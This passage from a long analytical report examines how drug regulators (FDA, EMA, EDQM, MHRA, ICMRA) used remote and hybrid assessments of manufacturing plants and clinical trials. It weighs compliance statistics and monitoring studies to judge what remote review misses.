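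Two kinds of request in the guidance are mandatory: records requests under section 704(a)(4), and requests for food importers' records of how they check their foreign suppliers. Live video is voluntary, even for a drug maker that must answer a records request. Before the video begins, the FDA tells the firm that it may refuse and asks for its consent, in writing where practicable. The firm can also withdraw partway through.

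| | Inspection | Records request | Remote interactive evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the firm have to take part? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the FDA opens it | Form 482, a notice of inspection | Form 4003, a request for records | A request by email or telephone, then consent |
| How the FDA reports faults | Form 483 | Often a written list of observations | Usually a written list of observations |
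| If the firm refuses | The FDA can take enforcement action | The FDA can take enforcement action | No penalty, though a decision on an application may take longer |

The main legal difference between an inspection and a remote assessment is that in an inspection, FDA officers physically enter the site under section 704(a)(1) of the Act. A remote interactive evaluation, however thorough, is therefore not an inspection. The FDA does not plan to run an assessment and an inspection of the same plant at the same time. If it finds a fault remotely and then inspects, its officers must confirm the fault on site before they can list it on a Form 483.

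The line is less strict for records, because under the 2022 law the FDA may rely on records it has requested to satisfy requirements for a preapproval or surveillance inspection where appropriate. The section of the Act that the FDA quotes for this covers records and other information, and the FDA treats live video as a separate, voluntary activity.

Under the final guidance, the FDA generally does not intend to record live video or screen sharing, and will tell the firm first if it does. It can ask for copies of records that its staff saw on screen. But a reviewer who later has a question about something in the background of the video will usually have no recording to check, and will have to rely on notes or ask for another session.

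The FDA still has no final guidance specifically on live video. It withdrew the emergency version in October 2023 and issued a new draft, which it continued to describe as a draft in September 2025. In that month's *Alternative Tools* guidance, the FDA kept live evaluations voluntary and warned again that declining one may prolong a decision on an application. It also said it would prioritize plants in the United States when using remote methods for new applications, to support the May 2025 executive order on domestic drug manufacturing. All nine evaluations the GAO counted were of plants abroad.

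## Distant assessments in Europe

While the FDA completed only nine video evaluations of drug plants in three years, European regulators used remote methods under a different legal system. Regulators in the European Union give a certificate of compliance to a plant that passes an examination, and during the pandemic they could issue one without a visit.

### Who inspects and who coordinates

National authorities inspect drug plants in the European Union (EU), and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates them. The EMA's scientific committees can request an inspection while they assess a medicine for sale across the EU. According to the EMA's yearly key figures, *Inspections and compliance*, inspectors carried out 226 good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspections at the committees' request in 2025. These are a small part of the total, because each country also runs its own inspection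 programme.

If a plant complies, the national authority issues a GMP certificate and enters it in a shared database called EudraGMDP. If its faults are serious enough, the authority issues a statement of non-compliance, and companies cannot sell medicines from that plant in the Union. The system covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM) is part of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the Union. It certifies that active ingredients meet the European Pharmacopoeia, the official collection of quality standards, and checks whether the plants that make them follow GMP. Most holders of its certificates are in Asia, so travel restrictions kept the EDQM from visiting most of them.

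### Certificates extended without a visit

In 2020, regulators extended the certificates of most existing plants through 2021, as RAPS reported. Plants in the EEA did not have to do anything to get the extension. Plants elsewhere kept their certificates unless an authority took action against them. The extension did not cover new premises or new products.

The automatic extension eventually ran until the end of 2024, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2025). By then inspectors had largely cleared the backlog of postponed visits. A plant with a valid certificate in early 2020 could therefore have kept supplying the European market for years before anyone examined it again, in person or remotely.

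New plants had no certificate to extend, so they needed some kind of examination. According to *Distant Assessment*, a trade press article, almost all inspectorates postponed routine inspections and increasingly tried alternatives, at first without a uniform procedure. The EMA published common guidance in November 2020.

### How a distant assessment works

The fourth version of these instructions is EMA's *Guidance related to GMP/GDP and PMF distant assessments* (2024). GDP is good distribution practice, the rules for storing and transporting medicines. A PMF, or plasma master file, is a dossier on the blood plasma used to make medicines. EMA defines a distant assessment as officials judging a site's compliance from documents and interviews, using communication technology, "without the inspectors being physically present".

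Inspectors first decide whether a distant assessment is feasible for the plant and product. They contact the site early to find out whether it can transfer large files and share the screens of its computer systems, or give them read-only access. They also ask whether it can send live pictures from smart glasses, mobile cameras or drones. They have to consider time zones and whether they need a translator. If a distant assessment proves unfeasible for a medicine under review at the EMA, the inspectors and the agency can change the timetable to allow an on-site inspection.

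Inspectors give the plant the same notice as for a visit and may ask for documents in advance. The plant normally hosts the video platform, whereas the FDA used its own accounts. Site drawings help inspectors work out where the camera is. The EMA also suggests that inspectors tell the plant at the end of each day which documents they will review the next day, so that staff have time to scan them. This saves time, but it gives a dishonest firm a night to alter a record. During a visit, an inspector can ask for a file and go with the employee to fetch it.

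Inspectors state in their report that they worked remotely, and whether and how they assessed the physical plant. If the result is positive, the authority issues a GMP certificate that gives "Distant Assessment" as the type of inspection, so other regulators and customers can see that nobody visited. An on-site inspection should follow once circumstances permit, and the authority may schedule it earlier than usual because the last examination was remote.

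If inspectors remotely find a critical deficiency at a new plant, the authority should put the plant's application on hold until they can visit. For an existing plant, the authority follows its normal procedure and may issue a statement of non-compliance without a visit. A new plant that passes the remote assessment gets its certificate straight away and is inspected later, so it can supply patients in the meantime even if the remote inspectors overlooked a serious fault.

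The European rules still allow a better test of remote review than the FDA's practice did, because inspectors should eventually visit every plant they assessed remotely, including those that passed. Comparing the remote and on-site findings would show some of what the remote inspectors missed. The comparison would be imperfect, because a visit might come years later and the visiting inspectors would normally have read the remote report.

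The guidance has a separate section on blood collection centres. The EMA allows distant assessments only for new centres whose operator already runs others in the same dossier, or to postpone the next visit to a centre that inspectors have already seen. A centre that manages its data electronically must give inspectors remote read-only access. The EMA forbids video and audio recording of these assessments, but inspectors are entitled to photographs of buildings, rooms and equipment.

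### What changed between 2020 and 2024

The EMA kept its definition of a distant assessment but expanded when inspectors may use one. The 2020 guidance was not meant for use "outside of crisis situations", according to the text quoted in *EMA Distant Assessment Guidance*, a trade summary. The 2024 version also lets inspectors assess a plant remotely when they are free to travel, if the plant has limited activities and a good compliance history.

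The EMA's examples of limited activities are an importer that handles paperwork but not the medicines themselves, a laboratory that runs only a few methods of analysis, and an inspection that only verifies that a firm has corrected earlier faults. Plants that make sterile or biotechnology products qualify only in a crisis, when no other form of supervision is possible. The EMA also advises against two distant assessments in a row at the same site, which prevents a plant from going a decade without a visit.

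The EMA published the fourth version of the guidance, but it is less clear whether the agency's inspectors' group formally adopted it. The text is dated 13 June 2024, the last day of one of the group's meetings. EMA's annual report lists the guidance among the documents published that year, but uses the word "adopted" only for the group's revised text on reference samples, not for the distant assessment guidance. The published file also has numbered lines, which regulators often use for drafts, though it is not labelled as a draft.

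### The EDQM's live-video pilot

Before the pandemic, the EDQM either visited a plant or judged it from documents. It hoped to learn more from live video than from documents, though it did not expect to learn as much as from a visit. The EDQM says that in September 2020 it asked for volunteers among plants it had already inspected that had a good GMP record. It chose Indian companies to keep the time difference manageable.

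The pilot needed more preparation than an on-site visit. The EDQM held teleconferences with each company and then a "dry run" to check the network in every area inspectors wanted to see. A data rate above 100 kilobytes per second was enough for steady video. Meeting rooms with broadband usually reached it, but wireless and mobile networks in manufacturing areas sometimes did not. Companies set up Wi-Fi, mobile networks or a mixture of the two.

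Plants that make active ingredients can contain explosive vapours, which an ordinary phone might ignite. The EDQM found that refineries already used "intrinsically safe" phones, which cannot ignite them. Companies filmed with phones, tablets and head-mounted devices. The EDQM used two web-conferencing applications so that it had a backup and inspectors could work in parallel sessions. Companies uploaded documents to a storage system on the EDQM's own premises.

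Inspectors and companies worked six to seven hours a day over several days. The inspectors all agreed that one or two days of jet lag were easier to bear than getting up very early for a whole week. FDA staff who watched Asian plants in the middle of the night had a similar complaint.

The trade summary *EDQM's Experience with Real-Time GMP Remote Inspections* reports that inspectors found "a number of minor and major deficiencies" and that the EDQM was satisfied with the results. It does not give the number of plants or deficiencies, and it mentions no critical deficiencies. The EDQM decided to make live video part of its inspection programme, mainly for when inspectors cannot travel or would not be safe. It will not use video to assess aseptic processes, in which workers fill a sterile product in conditions that must stay free of microbes.

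The most useful result is that inspectors found major deficiencies by live video, even at plants with good records. But nobody can work out what share of the faults they found, because there is no count of these deficiencies and nobody visited the same plants at about the same time.

The choice of plants also limits what the pilot can show. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 50 plants with a good record has a critical fault, compared with one in five plants with a poor record. A pilot of ten plants with good records would include no critical faults about four times out of five, and a method that missed every critical fault would then produce the same result as one that caught them all. Ten plants with poor records would include at least one critical fault about nine times out of ten, so the pilot could usually distinguish the two methods.

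Companies that volunteer probably also expect to do well, and they have a reason to make the technology work. The pilot could therefore provide little evidence about firms that hide a laboratory or point the camera away from a problem. The EDQM drew cautious conclusions and still requires a suitable compliance history before it uses the method.

### Certificates and statements of non-compliance, 2019 to 2025

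The table combines figures for 2019 to 2023 from the EMA's *Inspections and compliance* with those for 2024 and 2025 from the latest edition. The columns for plants outside the EEA are the sums of the EMA's separate figures for China, India, the United States and the rest of the world.

| Year | Certificates, EEA | Non-compliance statements, EEA | Certificates, elsewhere | Non-compliance statements, elsewhere | All certificates | All statements |
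|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,235 | 11 | 391 | 5 | 2,626 | 16 |
| 2020 | 1,695 | 1 | 148 | 0 | 1,843 | 1 |
| 2021 | 1,825 | 5 | 157 | 0 | 1,982 | 5 |
| 2022 | 1,730 | 2 | 401 | 4 | 2,131 | 6 |
| 2023 | 1,857 | 2 | 531 | 5 | 2,388 | 7 |
| 2024 | 1,634 | 4 | 476 | 6 | 2,110 | 10 |
| 2025 | 2,003 | 7 | 433 | 10 | 2,436 | 17 |

The number of certificates issued for plants outside the EEA fell by 62 per cent in 2020, compared with 24 per cent for plants inside it. Plants in India received 105 certificates in 2019 and 29 in 2021.

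Statements of non-compliance fell much more steeply, from 16 in 2019 to one in 2020. In 2020 and 2021, regulators issued 305 certificates for plants outside the EEA but no statements of non-compliance. At the 2019 rate, they would have issued about four. A drop from four to zero would seldom happen by chance alone, but the 2019 rate is based on only five cases.

Inspectors working remotely may have missed bad plants, but the figures fit other explanations just as well. The EMA counts distant assessments and inspections together in these figures, so the share of remote work in any year is unknown. Regulators also examined a different mix of plants during the pandemic. If they postponed visits to suspect plants because the work could not be done by video, the number of statements would have fallen even if remote inspectors missed nothing.

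The EMA's procedure for new plants may also have lowered the count. Under the 2024 guidance, a critical deficiency found remotely at a new plant puts the application on hold instead of leading directly to a statement. If inspectors did the same in 2020 and 2021, some serious remote findings would not appear in the table.

The figures for the EEA also suggest that remote work was not the only factor. Regulators there issued only two statements in 2023, when inspectors were visiting plants again, compared with 11 in 2019. The annual total did not pass its 2019 level until 2025.

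A statement of non-compliance is also a crude measure. A plant with several major faults can still receive a certificate if it agrees to correct them, so remote inspectors could have missed many such faults without changing the table. Recalls are no more informative. Batch recalls of centrally authorised medicines fell from 15 in 2020 to 10 in 2021 and stayed between nine and 11 a year through 2025, according to EMA's *Inspections and compliance* for 2024 and the following edition. This is mildly reassuring, but these medicines are only part of the market, and a recall usually requires somebody to notice the defect.

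The marking on the certificates makes a better test possible. A researcher could use it to find the plants in EudraGMDP that passed a distant assessment, then look up the results of their next inspection. This would show how many plants then received a statement of non-compliance, but it would not count smaller faults.

### The regulators' joint verdict

*Reflections on the regulatory experience of remote approaches to GCP and GMP* (2021), published in November by the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA), describes what a group of regulators had learned from these approaches. GCP is good clinical practice, the rules on how clinical trials are run and recorded. The British regulator chaired the working group, which included the FDA, the EMA and authorities from Japan, Canada, Brazil and Australia.

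The group concluded that remote work had kept up "at least a minimal regulatory oversight" during the pandemic and could remain one of regulators' tools afterwards. It did not think remote work could fully replace a programme of on-site inspections. The members could not agree on what to call it. Some accepted "remote inspection", while others preferred "distant assessment" because of the method's limits or their own laws.

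Interviews were less effective by video. Inspectors could not fully read body language or recognise evasive or nervous behaviour. They also could not always see who else was in the room, so a colleague off camera might have influenced the answers. Employees had more time to prepare replies, which made it harder to judge how well they knew their own procedures. When documents or people were slow to arrive, inspectors could not be sure whether somebody had interfered in the meantime.

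Inspectors also struggled to see damage to a ceiling or microbiology samples in an incubator, and had to give the camera operator detailed instructions for checks that take seconds in person. They could not walk up to a complicated set of pipes and point to a section where water might stagnate. They could not smell anything, and might not hear an alarm or a faulty machine. Metal cold rooms, plant rooms and large numbers of laboratory instruments interfered with the signal. Thinking back to on-site inspections, some inspectors wondered whether they would have missed important features of a plant's design if they had seen it only by video.

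The group ranked plants by how much an inspector needs to watch in order to judge them.

| Need for direct observation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Very high | Aseptic manufacturing; potent ingredients made on shared equipment |
| High | Biotechnology products that must contain few microbes; active ingredients; blood products |
| Moderate | Plants with a single product or only non-potent products; products sterilised in their final container |
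| Lower | Plants that only put finished medicines into outer packaging |
| Very low | Offices of importers that contract out all physical work; checks of corrected paperwork |

The EMA's 2024 guidance follows much the same order, since in normal times it allows distant assessments for importers that handle only paperwork and for checking corrections. The EDQM went further by using video to assess active-ingredient plants, which the group considered complex to observe, but it excluded aseptic processes.

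The group was more optimistic about electronic records, and thought inspectors could examine a firm's data integrity controls by screen sharing or by reviewing exported audit trails. Some regulators bought the software that drug laboratories use for chromatography data, to analyse firms' files themselves. Doing so could save time during a later visit, although few members had tried it. This experience counts against the claim by Oyster and colleagues that audit trails can only be reviewed on site, at least for laboratories with good electronic systems. Inspectors found that plants relying heavily on paper records were poorly suited to remote work.

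To reduce the company's control of the camera, some regulators asked government officials who lived near a foreign plant to carry the camera while inspectors directed them remotely. The official could verify only the premises, and the company had to agree. Some authorities could not use the method because of legal constraints or risk assessments.

The group's paper reflects the judgment of many experienced inspectors, but it contains no counts of faults found or missed. The group had limited experience of distant assessments to draw on and warned that this experience varied between countries. The foreign regulators that the GAO later questioned mostly agreed with the paper, but the EMA contributed to both exercises, so the two are not fully independent. Those regulators moved away from live video once they could travel, which is stronger evidence because it concerns what they did.

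### Hybrid inspections

From July 2022 to May 2024, ICMRA ran the trial of hybrid inspections that the FDA joined, with one regulator at the plant and another taking part remotely. One aim was to spare manufacturers separate inspections by several countries. ICMRA published the results in a summary report (ICMRA, 2025).

The organisers hoped for three applications in 18 months but received two, both for new manufacturing sites or extra capacity. One plant was inspected twice, making three inspections in total. The companies were Roche and Gilead, according to Korakianiti's *ICMRA Collaborative Hybrid Inspection Pilot (CHIP)*. For Roche, the Swiss regulator was on site and the FDA joined remotely, and for Gilead, the FDA was on site and Health Canada joined remotely. Other regulators, including the EMA, observed.

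The regulators followed a common 150-day timetable with two weeks for testing the technology. The remote team followed the procedures of the team on site, according to ICMRA. At the end, the two teams agreed on one list of deficiencies and reached a view on the plant's compliance at the same time. Industry participants were mostly positive, and each plant had fewer separate inspections than it otherwise would have. The method was more work for the regulators, though, because it required extra preparation and discussion.

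Remote participants still saw less than the team on site. The Japanese regulator, an observer, reported that nobody took a camera into the filling room, so its staff could not understand the layout of the room and the filling booth. This was the aseptic area, where workers and equipment can contaminate a sterile product. Sound and picture quality were sometimes poor, and observers did not always know which document the others were discussing. The Japanese staff concluded that remote regulators have to put a lot of trust in the lead authority. They suggested that the manufacturer film such rooms in advance, but the manufacturer would then choose what to show.

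Hybrid inspections come close to a fair comparison of remote and on-site review, because a remote team and an on-site team examine the same plant at the same time. But the teams talked throughout and agreed on a joint list of findings, so the pilot could not show what the remote team would have found alone. If the remote team had written down its findings before hearing from its colleagues in the plant, the pilot could have given a first estimate of how much remote inspectors miss, though three inspections would have been too few for a precise figure.

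ICMRA recommended extending the pilot for a year and considering a wider scope, partly because the restriction to medically important products had deterred companies. ICMRA reports that it had done both by September 2025.

### Present use

European regulators have largely returned to on-site inspections. EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026) describes 2025 as the year of "full return to normal operations" for GMP inspections. On 1 October 2025 the EU also began relying on FDA inspections of plants in third countries, under its agreement with the United States. In some cases, European authorities can now use an FDA on-site inspection report instead of travelling to the plant or assessing it remotely.

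The industry's own figures show the same pattern. The *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026) covers members of the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), which represents research-based drug companies. Regulators were on site for about 95 per cent of the domestic inspections that members reported, and about 75 per cent of those by foreign authorities. EFPIA describes live remote assessment as "not relevant currently". Most of the remaining remote work consisted of document reviews, mainly by Türkiye and Japan. Companies reported 36 of these reviews in 2025, down from 111 in 2024.

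EFPIA's survey leaves out contract manufacturers and misses many document reviews. In its data, most of the plants that foreign regulators inspected were in Europe, the United States and Singapore. When EFPIA compared its data with one agency's over three years, it had captured only about 37 per cent of that agency's inspections. The survey is a good guide to how regulators treat large, established companies, but not small suppliers of active ingredients in Asia.

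EFPIA also found that announced and unannounced inspections had similar outcomes. If warning a firm does little harm, that would count in favour of remote work, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The companies surveyed are among the least likely to hide a laboratory or invent records, and the FDA was the only regulator they reported as making unannounced visits abroad, with seven in 2025.

Regulators can still use remote methods during future travel bans and for work that needs little observation. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which inspectorates coordinate their standards, has issued guidance on remote assessments. The guidance defines a "fully interactive" assessment as one with live contact throughout, including video from the plant.

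## Remote checks of clinical trials

Clinical trials should be easier to examine remotely than factories, because much of the evidence is already electronic. Hospital staff record each participant's visit in the medical records, which are the source of the trial's data. They then copy the results the trial needs onto a case report form, usually on a computer. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, gathers the forms in a database. It also keeps a master file containing the protocol (the trial's detailed plan), contracts, training records and correspondence. Inspectors also have fewer processes to watch than in a factory, because regulators often examine a trial after it has finished.

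ICMRA, the regulators' coalition, reported that its members had successfully reviewed electronic master files, case report forms, patients' own symptom reports and treatment-allocation systems remotely. They had more trouble with the hospitals and clinics where trials take place. Some did not think a remote examiner could properly test the call buttons in a ward, check the emergency trolley or watch a nurse give a dose. Privacy rules in some countries also prevent regulators from remotely viewing medical records and signed consent forms, because these identify patients.

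### Inspections and monitoring visits

In a trial inspection, regulators check whether a hospital or sponsor followed good clinical practice (GCP). McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney (2025), who all work at the FDA, explain in *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* that the agency inspects only a few of the sites behind a drug application. It chooses them by risk and normally gives them notice, but inspections prompted by a complaint are usually unannounced.

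Monitoring is the sponsor's quality control while the trial is running. Traditionally, a monitor travels to each hospital and compares the case report forms with the medical records, a task known as source document verification. Mealer, Kittelson and colleagues (2013), in *Remote Source Document Verification in Two National Clinical Trials Networks*, cite estimates that this takes 46 per cent of a monitor's time on site and accounts for about 40 per cent of the cost of mid- and late-stage trials. They list a monitor's usual tasks and mark four as possible remotely: verifying data against the source, checking consent forms, confirming that participants were eligible, and reporting the recruitment rate. The four do not include checks on how the hospital stores and accounts for the trial drug.

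Monitors can catch mistakes early enough to correct them, but they work for the sponsor, which wants the trial to succeed. Inspectors are independent of the sponsor and also judge its monitoring. Most published comparisons of remote and on-site work concern monitoring, so they are only indirect evidence about regulators.

### Remote assessments by European and British regulators

In May 2020 a working group of European inspectors adopted EMA's *Guidance on remote GCP inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). The EMA called these checks inspections, although it called similar work at factories distant assessments. *EMA issues guidance on remote GCP inspections* (Mezher, 2020) reports that the agency considered remote inspections unfeasible at the hospitals where investigators, the doctors who run a trial locally, treat participants. The agency did not want to burden hospital staff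 during the pandemic, and privacy law could block access to patients' records. Remote inspections were therefore mainly limited to sponsors and contract research organisations, which run trials on a sponsor's behalf.

For these organisations, inspectors decided case by case whether a remote inspection was feasible, with the agreement of the EMA's committee on human medicines. The organisation had to give them access to its computer systems and provide technical support. Inspectors needed access to the electronic case report forms and to the master file's audit trails, activity logs and metadata. The EMA warned that preparation would be much more demanding than for an on-site visit, and that the inspection could take longer because inspectors might have to use several systems at once.

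Inspectors carried out few remote trial inspections for the EMA. In 2020 they did 34 inspections at the committee's request, seven fully remote and three partly remote, according to EMA's *Annual Report of the Good Clinical Practice Inspectors’ Working Group 2020* (2022). In 2021 they did 27, three fully remote and three partly remote, according to EMA's *Annual Report of the Good Clinical Practice (GCP) Inspectors Working Group (IWG)* (2022). They recorded 363 faults in 2020 and 286 in 2021, nearly 11 per inspection in both years. Neither report separates faults found remotely from those found on site.

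Even separate figures for remote assessments and visits would be hard to compare because of the selection effect. In 2020 inspectors found an average of 14 faults per sponsor and nine per hospital investigator. If most of the remote assessments that year were of sponsors, those assessments could show more faults than visits did, even if inspectors missed some by working remotely. In 2021 the EMA carried out no routine trial inspections, and all 27 examinations had a specific trigger. Critical faults rose from 4.4 to 8.4 per cent of the total, but that could be because inspectors examined a different mix of sites.

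Before the pandemic, inspectors at Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) often spent the first day of a trial inspection in their own office, reading documents they had requested in advance. In *Conduct of remote inspections* (2021), Wakelin-Smith and Vinter, both senior MHRA inspectors, describe how they extended this remote work to whole assessments. They used Microsoft Teams to exchange files, interview staff and chat with their hosts. Where they could, they logged in to a laboratory's systems from their own desks, and otherwise they used shared desktop sessions. They also had laboratories send raw data, which they analysed with the MHRA's own copies of the software.

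The MHRA used these methods for several bioequivalence trials, which test whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original. Staff at the clinics and laboratories gave tours using phones or tablets. Wakelin-Smith and Vinter recommend having one employee present the tour and another operate the camera.

Inspectors had difficulty reaching much of the evidence remotely. Many laboratory instruments were not connected to a network. Procedures and training records were kept in separate systems with their own access restrictions. Some laboratories kept paper records, and staff had to scan logbooks and equipment records as well as the trial documents. Requesting files and clarifying answers took longer than in person, and poor internet connections disrupted interviews and tours.

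ICMRA reports two further obstacles that are specific to trials. Some contract research organisations refused remote access because their systems also held other clients' confidential information. Remote access to allocation data also made it harder to protect the blinding in double-blind trials, where neither the participants nor the doctors know who is receiving which treatment. Some regulators limited access to one inspector or waited to look at the data on site.

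Wakelin-Smith and Vinter say they made "significant findings" remotely, but they give no numbers and no comparison with findings from on-site visits. They think remote work is best for narrow tasks, such as reviewing data, following up a known problem or checking that an organisation has corrected a fault. For broader programmes, they expect regulators to combine remote and on-site work.

### The Beijing Cancer Hospital comparison

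The most detailed figures on remote and on-site checks come from sponsors' monitors at Beijing Cancer Hospital, which was running 572 drug trials with 3,718 participants by the end of July 2020. When the pandemic kept monitors away, the hospital built a system that combined its medical records, laboratory results, scans and treatment orders. Monitors logged in over an encrypted connection and could see each participant's hospital data.

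*Minimizing the Impact of the COVID-19 Epidemic on Oncology Clinical Trials* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that 176 monitors from 76 sponsors and research companies used the system between February and July 2020. They checked 1,318 participants in 228 trials and logged 3,820 findings. On-site monitoring of the same trials during the same months of 2019 covered 1,120 participants and produced 3,978 findings.

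The table shows findings per 100 participants. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal.

| Type of finding | On-site, 2019 | Remote, 2020 | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case report forms | 71.88 | 72.08 | 0.91 |
| Visits that broke the protocol | 51.69 | 64.42 | below 0.001 |
| Doses that broke the protocol | 24.91 | 54.10 | below 0.001 |
| Adverse events | 57.41 | 38.92 | below 0.001 |
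| Other medicines taken during the trial | 35.80 | 33.00 | 0.15 |
| Original records | 78.04 | 11.68 | below 0.001 |
| Biological samples | 14.20 | 11.08 | 0.02 |
| Other trial drug problems | 10.63 | 2.50 | below 0.001 |
| Informed consent | 10.63 | 2.05 | below 0.001 |

Remote monitors logged far fewer findings on original records, consent, adverse events and trial drugs. The rates of findings on case report forms and other medicines were about the same. Fu and colleagues also describe the rates for biological samples as similar, but their table gives a P value of 0.02, so by the usual standard the remote rate was significantly lower.

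A lower rate could mean that staff made fewer errors or that monitors detected a smaller share of them. Suppose that in 2019 the original records contained 100 errors per 100 participants and monitors found 78. If monitors found 12 the next year, the hospital could have cut its errors to about 15, with monitors still finding 78 per cent of them, or there could still have been 100 errors, of which monitors found only 12.

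Remote monitors probably missed many faults in original records that a monitor with the paper file would have seen. The rate fell by 85 per cent during the pandemic, and it is hard to see why record-keeping would have improved so much in a year when the hospital was short of staff. Fu and colleagues say that the system needed to become better at extracting data from paper records.

Other categories are harder to judge. The hospital enrolled only 28 new participants a month during the outbreaks, about a sixth of the 2019 rate, so monitors had fewer new consent forms to check. Participants also came to the hospital less often in the first outbreak, so staff may have had fewer chances to make errors in recording adverse events. Reports of trial drug problems may have fallen because remote monitors could not count the stock in the pharmacy.

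The increase in visits and doses that broke the protocol was probably real. Participants could not travel, and during the first outbreak the rate of mistimed doses was six times higher than a year earlier. Remote monitors could see these errors because the hospital's computers recorded their dates.

That increase also makes the overall figures for remote monitoring look better than they should. Remote monitors logged 290 findings per 100 participants, compared with 355 on site, a drop of 18 per cent. Excluding findings about the original records, the rates are almost identical, at 278 and 277. This is a coincidence, because the extra findings of missed visits and doses made up for fewer findings on consent, adverse events and drugs. Someone who looked only at the totals might conclude that remote monitors missed little apart from faults in the original records.

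The P values may also overstate how certain the differences are. Fu and colleagues used a chi-square test, which assumes that each participant counts once in a category. If one participant had several faulty records, the findings were not independent. This hardly matters for a drop from 78 to 12, but it might matter for the findings on biological samples.

All four researchers worked at the hospital, and they present its remote system as a success. Alongside the 3,820 findings, they report an error rate of zero for the trials, which presumably refers to major procedural errors. The comparison did not include a later check of the paper files for a random sample of participants.

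### A randomised test of source checking

Mealer and colleagues had run a fairer but much smaller comparison years before the pandemic. It covered five American hospitals in two research networks, one studying acute lung injury in adults and the other rare liver diseases in children. They randomly assigned 32 trial participants who were due for a monitoring visit to two groups of 16. For the first group, a monitor checked the data remotely two to four weeks before the visit, then looked on site only for values they could not find remotely. For the second group, the monitor did all the checking on site. Each network used the same monitor for both methods.

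| | Adults, remote | Adults, on-site | Children, remote | Children, on-site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Values checked | 2,965 | 2,608 | 198 | 183 |
| Values the monitor could not find alone | 14 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Values that differed from the source | 321 | 262 | 13 | 1 |
| Minutes per value | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

The remote monitors found more than 99 per cent of the values. Among the adults, 10.8 per cent of the values checked remotely and 10.0 per cent of those checked on site differed from the medical records. If remote monitors had overlooked many mismatches, the remote rate should have been clearly lower. The children's figures are too small to support a conclusion, since a single badly kept file could explain the 13 mismatches.

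Remote checking was slower in both networks, although the differences were not statistically significant. This matches the experience of the MHRA's inspectors. Each of the five hospitals used a different records system, so technical staff had to arrange access separately at each one.

Random assignment largely removes the selection effect that complicates the Beijing figures, but Mealer and colleagues tested only data verification, in which a monitor confirms that two records agree. If a nurse writes down a blood pressure she never measured and copies it correctly onto the case report form, the monitor will pass it whether working remotely or on site. The hospitals also had electronic records and gave the monitors direct access to them, which many hospitals would not do during the pandemic.

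Researchers in a British trial of when to induce labour in women with high blood pressure hoped for similar access. *WILL (When to Induce Labour to Limit risk in pregnancy hypertension)* describes how they monitored five hospitals remotely, mainly by having staff scan and redact patients' notes. They had not accessed electronic records directly because of data protection concerns. Hospital staff therefore chose and prepared the pages the monitors saw, much as drug firms did when they answered the FDA's records requests.

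According to *Conducting clinical trials during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the Australasian Kidney Trials Network decided against remote source checking because it thought that redacting and scanning records would take too much work and put patients' privacy at risk. Instead, monitors called each hospital, using a checklist of priority data and common risks, and told staff beforehand which topics they would cover. The network also cited research showing that source checking does not uncover most of the significant queries about trial data. If so, remote monitors could check sources as well as on-site monitors do and still miss more of the important problems, because most of those come to light in other parts of a visit.

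The Association of Clinical Research Organizations, an industry group, collected data from three of its member companies for January to June 2020. *Risk-Based Monitoring in Clinical Trials* reports that remote monitoring increased sharply up to the peak of the pandemic in April and "effectively captured protocol deviations" even then. This finding fits the Beijing figures on missed visits and doses, though few monitors were at the hospitals to check it.

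The FDA let sponsors decide when remote monitoring was enough. *FDA´s Q&As regarding Clinical Trials during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a trade summary of its guidance, says a sponsor may need to follow up on site if a hospital has odd data or more errors, protocol violations or dropouts than others. Like the FDA's records requests, this rule is better at finding careless hospitals than dishonest ones.

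### FDA trial inspections after 2019

McGuire and colleagues analysed 2,836 routine trial inspections that the FDA completed from 2017 to 2023 to support drug applications. About 86 per cent were inspections of clinical investigators, and most of the rest were of sponsors and contract research organisations. The table shows how often inspectors issued a Form 483.

| Year | Inspections | Ended with a Form 483 | Share |
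|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 527 | 124 | 23.5% |
| 2018 | 465 | 89 | 19.1% |
| 2019 | 461 | 90 | 19.5% |
| 2020 | 284 | 44 | 15.5% |
| 2021 | 350 | 64 | 18.3% |
| 2022 | 346 | 43 | 12.4% |
| 2023 | 403 | 42 | 10.4% |

Inspectors issued the form in 21 per cent of inspections from 2017 to 2019 and in 14 per cent from 2020 to 2023. Remote work cannot have caused this fall directly, because McGuire and colleagues left out all remote regulatory assessments and counted only inspections that involved a visit.

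The analysis therefore doesn't show whether remote assessments found more or fewer faults than visits. It does show that the rate of faults can change a great deal without a switch between on-site and remote inspection. A researcher comparing remote assessments in 2021 with visits in 2018 would have to allow for this trend before attributing any difference to remote work.

The FDA's choice of sites does not readily explain the fall in the rate of faults. Only 37 of the 284 inspections in 2020 were abroad, a much smaller share than usual. But foreign sites had slightly better results than American ones over the whole period, so inspecting proportionally fewer of them should have raised the rate. The FDA also gave preference to urgently needed drugs, but how that affected the results is unclear.

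Inspectors may have examined less during the pandemic. Pink Sheet's *Good Clinical Practice Inspections Take On Narrower Focus During Pandemic* reports that an FDA official told other regulators that staff had to limit their requests for documents and interviews to the most important issues. This limit applied to both in-person inspections and remote assessments. The narrower focus could help explain the figures for 2020 to 2022, but probably not the low rate in 2023, when the emergency was ending.

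McGuire and colleagues suggest that trials may really have improved, partly because electronic systems help hospitals and sponsors correct errors as they occur. Better training in GCP may also have helped. The decline began before the pandemic and continued after it, which supports gradual causes like these, though McGuire and colleagues did not test this explanation.

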